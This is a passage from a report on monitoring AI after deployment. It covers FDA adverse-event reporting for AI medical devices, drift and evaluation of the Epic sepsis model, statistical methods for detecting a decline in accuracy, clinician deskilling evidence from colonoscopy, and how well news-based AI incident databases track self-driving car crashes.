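| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Such a malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
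| Hospital or similar facility | Malfunction | Nobody | None |

Manufacturers must report within five working days if the event calls for action to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Doctors' offices are not required to report, but doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

The FDA therefore gets most of its information from manufacturers, whose reporting deadline starts only when they hear of an event. Manufacturers file more than 95% of all reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). They filed 241 of the 266 reports about machine-learning devices from January 2015 to October 2021, while hospitals and other facilities filed 11. Tomes, who owns a company that searches device reports for patterns, has urged the FDA to require doctors to report faulty devices directly to the agency, according to RAPS, a society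 for regulatory professionals.

According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report contains the names of the device and manufacturer, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other) and the dates of the event and the report. It also has space for a written account of the event and the manufacturer's comments. The FDA warns that a report is not evidence that the device caused the event. It also warns that the reports alone can't be used to work out how common a problem is, because many events go unreported and MAUDE has no figures on how often devices are used.

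### One missed cancer

Suppose a hospital uses AI software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans. The software marks nothing on the scan of a woman with early lung cancer, and the radiologist, perhaps reassured by that, finds nothing either. The woman is told her scan is clear, and since nobody knows the cancer was missed, nobody files a report.

Fourteen months later, a different hospital finds the tumour. Its doctors are focused on treating the patient and have little reason to think about an old scan stored elsewhere. If they never ask for it, the case is recorded as a cancer that doctors found late.

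If the doctors do ask for it, they may see a small shadow that the radiologist overlooked. But they cannot tell that an AI product was involved unless the radiologist's signed findings mention the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists this failure to connect an event with a device among the reasons for poor reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a common culture of not reporting.

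Even if the first hospital hears about the tumour and finds that its software marked nothing, it can't tell whether the software was faulty. If the product is supposed to find 90 cancers in 100, one missed cancer could mean that it is working as advertised or that it has started to miss 30 in 100. The hospital has no duty to report a malfunction. If it decides that the software contributed to a serious injury, it has to tell the manufacturer, but not the FDA.

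The manufacturer then investigates, and may conclude that the software performed as designed and that the radiologist should have caught the tumour. If it files a report, the FDA receives it along with two million others that year. An FDA analyst would need similar reports from other hospitals to suspect a pattern, and each of those would have to get through the same steps. If there were five steps and only half the cases got through each, about 3 in 100 would reach the FDA.

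Injury reports do occasionally include missed diagnoses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow to the heart. The patient later had serious chest pain, and the error came to light because a CT scan contradicted the earlier result. HeartFlow reported an injury, although after investigating, it attributed the error to an analyst and not the software.

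Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device itself had not failed. That is reasonable for judging the software alone, but patients' care depends on both the software and the people using it, and mistakes in use may be more dangerous than problems with the device. In the 266 reports mentioned above, problems with use were only 7% of the total, but 56% of them involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of device problems.

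### What researchers found in the reports

Babic and colleagues were the first to systematically assess MAUDE for AI devices. The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by August 2024. The researchers' dataset contains 823 devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and 943 reports.

Most of the 943 reports involved two products, a bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms (319 reports) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). The researchers say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown suggests the reports were less concentrated, because the four largest product categories account for 776 of them, or 82%. Either way, the reports contain very little about most AI products.

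A large number of reports does not show that a product is bad. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturer may simply be more diligent about reporting. They also note that some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

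Many reports also lacked basic facts:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations are a weakness of MAUDE for all devices, but they matter more for AI. A model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients, and without locations nobody can see that the reports come from similar hospitals.

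A study published in 2025 followed all 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 36 of the devices (5.2%) had any reported adverse events, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death among the 489 events. Babic and colleagues found about twice as many events, partly because the two studies chose different devices and matched them to reports differently. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searches for reports on AI devices as highly burdensome, with much manual screening, because standard device names include no codes for AI.

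A report about an AI device does not necessarily mean the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 (25.2%) potentially concerned the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell.

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, counted 244 stand-alone AI devices, in ten product categories, with no adverse events or recalls. The count is not quite right, since Babic and colleagues list two reports in one of those categories, software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Hardian offers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last, because even an algorithm that is 95% accurate is wrong one time in 20. This argument is only partly convincing,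 because many of those errors are harmless once a radiologist catches them, and the law does not require a report for each one. Still, it is hard to believe that so many widely used products have produced almost no reportable harm.

Recalls provide a partial check on the reports. A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device that breaks FDA law, and can be anything from a software update to a withdrawal from the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the regulators of 18 European countries. In the 691-device study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event on record. Some manufacturers presumably found the faults in their own tests before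 anyone was harmed, but a regulator who waited for injury reports would have had no warning about more than half of these devices. The faults were not all trivial. MedTech Dive reported that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause in another study, of 60 AI devices with 182 recalls.

### Late reports and misfiled deaths

Reports about devices in general often arrive too late to serve as an early warning. A study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues in the medical journal *BMJ* examined 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers made between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Schneider, manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. The widely quoted figure of nearly 30% includes both the late reports and those with missing or impossible dates, so the share that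 was demonstrably late is 13.6%.

Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, which often arrived in large batches. For one glucose monitor, on-time reports came in throughout the period, but all the late ones arrived in the month the company announced a recall. Anyone following the monitor's monthly count would have seen it jump only after the company knew about the problem.

Reports can also give the wrong type of event. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021) used software to search MAUDE reports from 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died". It found 290,141 reports, of which reporters had filed 151,145 as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that 23% described a patient's death. That implies about 31,552 misfiled deaths, or 17% of all the deaths in the reports found. Misfiling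 matters because, according to the study, death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. The FDA says it reviews all the reports it receives, but with two million a year it probably cannot give them all the same attention.

Reports can also link a device to harm it may not have caused. Babic and colleagues found only two reports of deaths among their 943. Both were about the glucose monitor, and there was no indication in either case that the device had been involved.

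### Sentinel and active surveillance

Even prompt and complete reporting would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient can't call the prediction wrong, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can see that the model overestimates the risk.

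For medicines, the FDA can make that kind of comparison with Sentinel, an active surveillance system it built after Congress called for one in 2007. Sentinel uses the records of health insurers and hospital systems, which store their own data in a common format. FDA staff first define the drug, a comparison drug, the harm and the period in which it would have to occur. A coordinating centre turns this into a program and sends it to the insurers and hospitals. Each runs the program on its own records and returns summary results, such as the number of patients who took each drug and how many of them had a stroke. The centre combines these results without receiving patients' full records.

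The query counts how many patients were exposed to a drug, which MAUDE does not, and it doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the established alternative, and found no higher rate of bleeding. Doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so they were probably less inclined to report it. However, a later FDA study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths.

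A similar query could catch the missed lung cancers. It would calculate the share of patients whose scans the software had passed as clear but who were diagnosed with lung cancer within, say, 18 months. Suppose the rate is 1 per 1,000 with one version of the software and 1.5 per 1,000 with the next. A hospital that scans 4,000 patients with each version would see four cancers and then six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 200,000 patients per version, the counts would be 200 and 300, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

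Sentinel can't run this query today because the records rarely identify the software. A pharmacy's claim to an insurer has a code for the exact drug, but a claim for a scan usually has no code for the AI that helped to read it. Everhart and colleagues suggest adding each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and health records. The version matters too. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI devices in which manufacturers had updated the software of 44.9% of them. The FDA's labelling rules already provide for an identifier that includes the version number of stand-alone software, so the main task is to copy it into the patient's file. Hospitals would also have to store the software's output, especially when it found nothing.

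Even with all of this, the query would be slow to find missed lung cancers, which may take a year or more to become apparent. It would work much faster for software that looks for bleeding in the brain, where a miss often becomes obvious within days.

### The FDA's plans and the objections

The FDA has begun to look for ways to monitor AI devices after sale. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks hospitals, companies and others how they measure performance in daily use, which data they rely on and what prompts them to investigate a decline. It notes that tests on past data, the main way of evaluating many AI devices, are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The request says it is not a proposal for new policy.

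In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they reach the market. It received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

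The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, to monitor how AI devices perform in use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026, having extended its own reporting network to AI errors in August. In November it was looking for hospitals to help develop an evaluation method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Hospitals that volunteer to help develop the evaluation method probably monitor their software better than most, so their results may look better than those of the sector as a whole.

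Babic and colleagues would have manufacturers do more of the work by filing a quarterly report whenever they significantly update a model's training data or its conditions of use change substantially. This would give the FDA a record of changes that it now lacks. But a manufacturer can't report a change it doesn't know about, such as a hospital starting to treat older patients.

Industry's main worry is that the rules will be too burdensome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber wants monitoring requirements to rise gradually with a device's risk. It argues that abrupt boundaries between categories would lead manufacturers to design products to stay just below a boundary instead of making them safer. It also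 wants industry and standards bodies to help develop evaluation methods.

The point about boundaries is sound, and few would object to monitoring riskier devices more closely, but it is hard to decide how to measure the risk. The FDA's paper proposes considering how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, and the Chamber supports that approach. Neither criterion includes the number of hospitals that use the product, so a tool that only makes suggestions to a radiologist could rank low on both even if a faulty update reached hundreds of hospitals on the same night.

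The Chamber also asks the FDA to decide whether software meets the legal definition of a medical device before assessing its risk. Congress has excluded some kinds of software from that definition, and manufacturers do not have to report injuries involving such software to MAUDE. Some tools that hospitals use to predict which patients will deteriorate have never gone through FDA review.

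## Hospital prediction tools: decline that no alarm reports

A tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate can lose accuracy for years without causing an event that anyone would report. A hospital can notice the decline only if it keeps calculating the share of deteriorating patients the tool misses. The best-known example is a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail.

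### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used electronic health records from Epic Systems. Epic built its first sepsis model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

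Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

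*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in June 2021, reported an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

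Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise, though he said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The researchers also ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, and so learns very little from a high score after the order.

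The model may never have worked well at Michigan, so the result there does not show that it had declined. Its AUC in several outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes another study, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital that knew only the developer's figure could not have told whether the model's AUC at its own site was near 0.83 or below 0.5, the level of chance.

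### The alerts when COVID-19 arrived

There is better evidence of a change over time from the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, lined up the records of 24 hospitals by the week of each health system's first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Sepsis alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
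| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Over the six weeks, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still slightly down, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. Someone tracking only the number of alerts would have noticed the change a week later than someone tracking that share.

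Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified. But even a justified alert could lead staff to follow procedures designed for bacterial sepsis, which did not necessarily suit a patient with a virus.

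Alerts are easy to monitor because a hospital can count them the same day, without waiting for a diagnosis. But each health system could see only its own count. With a shared chart, Michigan's staff would have seen within weeks that the problem was not local. Instead, the comparison appeared in a journal in November 2021, about a year and a half after they switched the alerts off.

### The second version

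Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results supported Epic's own figure, which was 0.83 to 0.86.

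The model still behaved differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis. The evaluation also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

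Many hospitals have kept the old version. In May 2025, 125 health care organisations used it and 78 used the new one, according to Epic's figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have checked that the old version works for their patients, but these figures don't show how many did.

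### Three kinds of drift

A model's accuracy can change after deployment because its inputs change, because the outcome becomes more or less common, or because the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The pandemic plausibly brought all three:

| What drifts | Example from the pandemic | What a hospital needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Planned surgery stops, so the remaining patients have more abnormal readings | The readings, available at once |
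| Outcomes | Organ failure becomes more common among the patients | Confirmed diagnoses |
| Relation between them | Fever and fast breathing more often mean a virus than bacterial sepsis | Each patient's score, matched to a confirmed diagnosis |

If x is a patient's readings and y is whether the patient develops sepsis, then input drift is a change in p(x), how common each set of readings is. Outcome drift is a change in p(y), how common sepsis is. A change in the relation is a change in p(y | x), the chance of sepsis for a patient with given readings. The model estimates p(y | x), so this kind of drift makes the model itself wrong.

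Software can easily monitor a model's inputs, and many monitoring tools start there. But inputs can change harmlessly, for instance when a hospital admits more young patients whom the model scores correctly. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look normal. If a hospital starts treating infections sooner, patients with the same readings on arrival will develop sepsis less often, and monitoring those readings won't detect the change.

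A model can go a few months without drifting. Dutta and colleagues calculated the new model's accuracy every week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and found no decline. They had trained the model on patients from the year before, so it had little time to become outdated.

### Late, missing and disputed diagnoses

To measure accuracy, a hospital needs labels, which are records of whether each patient really had the condition. For some tools the labels come late, as with the lung cancers that may take a year or more to become apparent. For sepsis they arrive within days, but there are several ways to define them. Dutta and colleagues judged the same model on the same 198,494 encounters by three standard definitions:

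| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital switched from the SEP-1 definition of sepsis to the public health definition, its model's AUC would drop from 0.94 to 0.85, even with the same patients and no change to the model. That is a bigger drop than many kinds of drift would cause.

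Missing labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model doesn't flag a patient with sepsis, and doctors also miss the case and never give antibiotics, the patient is recorded as not having sepsis and the model's error isn't counted. Doctors can find some of these patients by reading their full files, but doing this for every patient would take far too long.

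### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

A model can also appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without intervention, and the model flags 80 of them in time, so its sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) is 80%. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 40 of them. The hospital then records 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of which the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. The alerts for the 40 patients who avoided sepsis count as false alarms. If staff had prevented 72 cases instead, the measured sensitivity would be 29% (8 of 28).

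Alerts can also bias the figures in the other direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small. In general, though, a hospital can't tell from its records alone which bias is larger.

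The problem gets worse if a developer retrains a model on these records. Patients whom the alerts saved appear in the data as people with alarming readings who turned out fine, so the retrained model gives similar patients lower risk scores. Zona Medica's *The 'model-eat-model world' of clinical AI* describes research on this by Akhil Vaid and others at Mount Sinai in New York. Their 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* simulated the use of prediction models on data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, varying how often doctors acted on a warning and how well the treatment worked.

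In one simulation, researchers set a model that predicted death to catch 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. In another, they built the death model after doctors had started using a model for kidney injury, and its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When doctors used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The size of these effects depends on assumptions about treatment that may not hold in a real hospital. But the simulations show that one supplier's tool can spoil the data another supplier relies on, and that neither supplier would ordinarily know.

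The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to run a model silently. Dutta and colleagues stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment. This works before a hospital starts using a model, but afterwards staff depend on the alerts. For that reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently side by side. A hospital could withhold a random sample of alerts, but that would be hard to justify if the alerts help patients.

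### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Even with perfect labels, a small decline takes many cases to detect. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%. A hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs:

```
n = [ (1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.80 − 0.75) ]²
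  ≈ 418
```

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of noticing the fall. Because the size of the fall is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 29 cases.

| Who checks | Confirmed cases per month | Time to collect 418 cases |
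|---|---|---|
| One small hospital | 10 | 42 months |
| Five such hospitals together | 50 | 8 months |
| Fifty such hospitals together | 500 | Less than one month |

Ten cases a month is realistic for a small hospital. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. Michigan, a large teaching hospital, had 1,345 cases in four months, so it could detect the same fall on its own in under six weeks.

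Pooling works this well only if sensitivity falls at all the hospitals. Suppose it falls at only five of the fifty, perhaps because they installed a faulty update. Sensitivity across the whole group then drops from 80% to 79.5%, and it would take about 40,000 cases, or more than six years, to notice. Pooling only those five hospitals would shorten this to eight months, but someone would have to know which hospitals had the update.

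The hospitals' data also have to be comparable. If some hospitals change their definition of sepsis or their alert threshold, the pooled sensitivity may change even though the model is the same. However, hospitals don't have to hand over patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and combined only the results, much as Sentinel does for medicines.

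### A running check: the CUSUM chart

The calculation above assumes that someone waits for 418 cases and then tests once. A hospital that repeated the test every month would raise false alarms much more often than 5% of the time, because each test is another chance to be unlucky. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by updating a single number, S, after every confirmed case. It starts at zero and can't go below it:

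```
new S = max(0, old S + w)

w = ln(0.75 / 0.80) = −0.065   if the model flagged the patient
w = ln(0.25 / 0.20) = +0.223   if the model missed the patient
```

Each w is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the result at 75% sensitivity divided by its probability at 80%. One miss raises S by about as much as three and a half catches lower it. S therefore tends to fall back to zero at 80% sensitivity, where there are four catches for every miss, and to climb at 75%, where there are three. The hospital chooses a limit in advance and investigates when S passes it.

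With a limit of 3, the chart would detect a fall to 75% after roughly 300 cases on average and give a false alarm about once every 2,500 cases. The small hospital with 10 cases a month would have one false alarm in about 20 years, but it would take two and a half years to detect the fall, even though the chart uses each case as soon as it arrives. Fifty hospitals together would detect it in less than three weeks, but they would have a false alarm every five months, so they would probably want a higher limit.

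Some researchers try to avoid waiting for labels. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that gives radiologists a confidence score for another model's output on each scan. This can help with the patient at hand, but every unnecessary warning adds to the radiologist's work. The hospital also still needs confirmed diagnoses to check whether the confidence scores themselves are drifting.

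### How many hospitals check

National surveys suggest that most US hospitals do some checking, but they provide little information about its quality. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored it. The figures are lower for stricter measures. Using 2023 survey data, Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Citing that study, Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any internal validation.

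None of these figures separates hospitals that tested a model once from those that keep checking it, and a single test at the start can't detect drift. Hospitals also have little guidance on monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, called for more research and advice on how to do it.

The evidence from 2026 comes from studies of individual health systems that have large academic hospitals and their own researchers. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the new sepsis model to validate it locally. Local validation is a good way to find out whether the model works at all, because a few dozen cases are enough to identify a very bad one. But a hospital with 10 cases a month could validate the model conscientiously and still take years to notice a five-point decline.

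### When clinicians lose practice

Hospitals count on their staff to catch what a tool misses. If staff become worse at this, patients are less safe even if the model hasn't changed, and a chart of the model's sensitivity will not show the staff's decline. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

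Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

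Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

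Other causes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation as another possible cause.

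The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who worked over the same months without ever using AI. Detection rates can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, detection rose by 4 points at sites with AI but fell slightly at sites without it, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and have asked for proper trials.

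Later studies have not found the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, used CUSUM charts to track doctors' detection rates at one Japanese centre for three years. Without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this reassuring but noted that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial also states that the Polish decline occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

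*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in Norway in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It compares the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, not a significant change. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, this final rate was not significantly higher than the rate before AI.

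The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. It tested doctors after the AI had been removed, when they worked unaided every day, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A decline that lasts only as long as the AI is in use would fit both results. The Norwegian numbers are also compatible with a fall of up to about five points among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. Okumura's group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that the studies differ too much in period, population and method for a definite conclusion, which seems right. The evidence does not establish that AI damages clinicians' unaided performance, but it does justify measuring that performance.

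Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulations with the AI switched off. A hospital that leaves the AI on for every patient has no unaided examinations to count. By the same formula as before, a hospital would need about 330 unaided examinations to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in three months, and at that rate reaching 330 would take more than two years.

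Colonoscopy is also an unusually easy case, because doctors already had a standard measure of their own performance. Hospitals have no routine measure of how well nurses and doctors recognise sepsis without alerts. They might first learn this during a cyberattack or a computer failure, and if the fault were at a shared supplier, many hospitals would find out on the same day.

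## Autonomous vehicles: a test of public AI incident databases

A hospital can check its prediction tools against its own patients' diagnoses, but anyone who wants to know whether harm from AI is increasing across many organisations has no such record. They usually have to rely on public databases built mostly from news reports. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check these databases, because California requires companies testing the cars to report their collisions and the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the news-based record with the official one and found that the two had almost nothing in common.

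### How the databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database, and found that 123 named people had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some actively search for incidents. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

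The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The larger total is partly an artefact of the monitor's four-day window for grouping related articles, since a follow-up article a month later can become a second incident. When the researchers searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

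An event appears in either database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that an AI system was involved, records it and tells others, and a journalist or contributor then picks it up. Some cases drop out at each step, as with medical device reports. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user reaches the databases easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, which its operator might eventually replace without anyone having identified the problem. Field-level monitoring most needs to catch this kind of slow, widespread harm.

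### How a count can rise while the risk falls

Suppose a company's self-driving cars become safer while the company expands and journalists take more interest in it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 2 million | 6 million |
| Crashes | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes per million miles | 10 | 5 |
| Share of crashes in the news | 10% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 2 | 6 |

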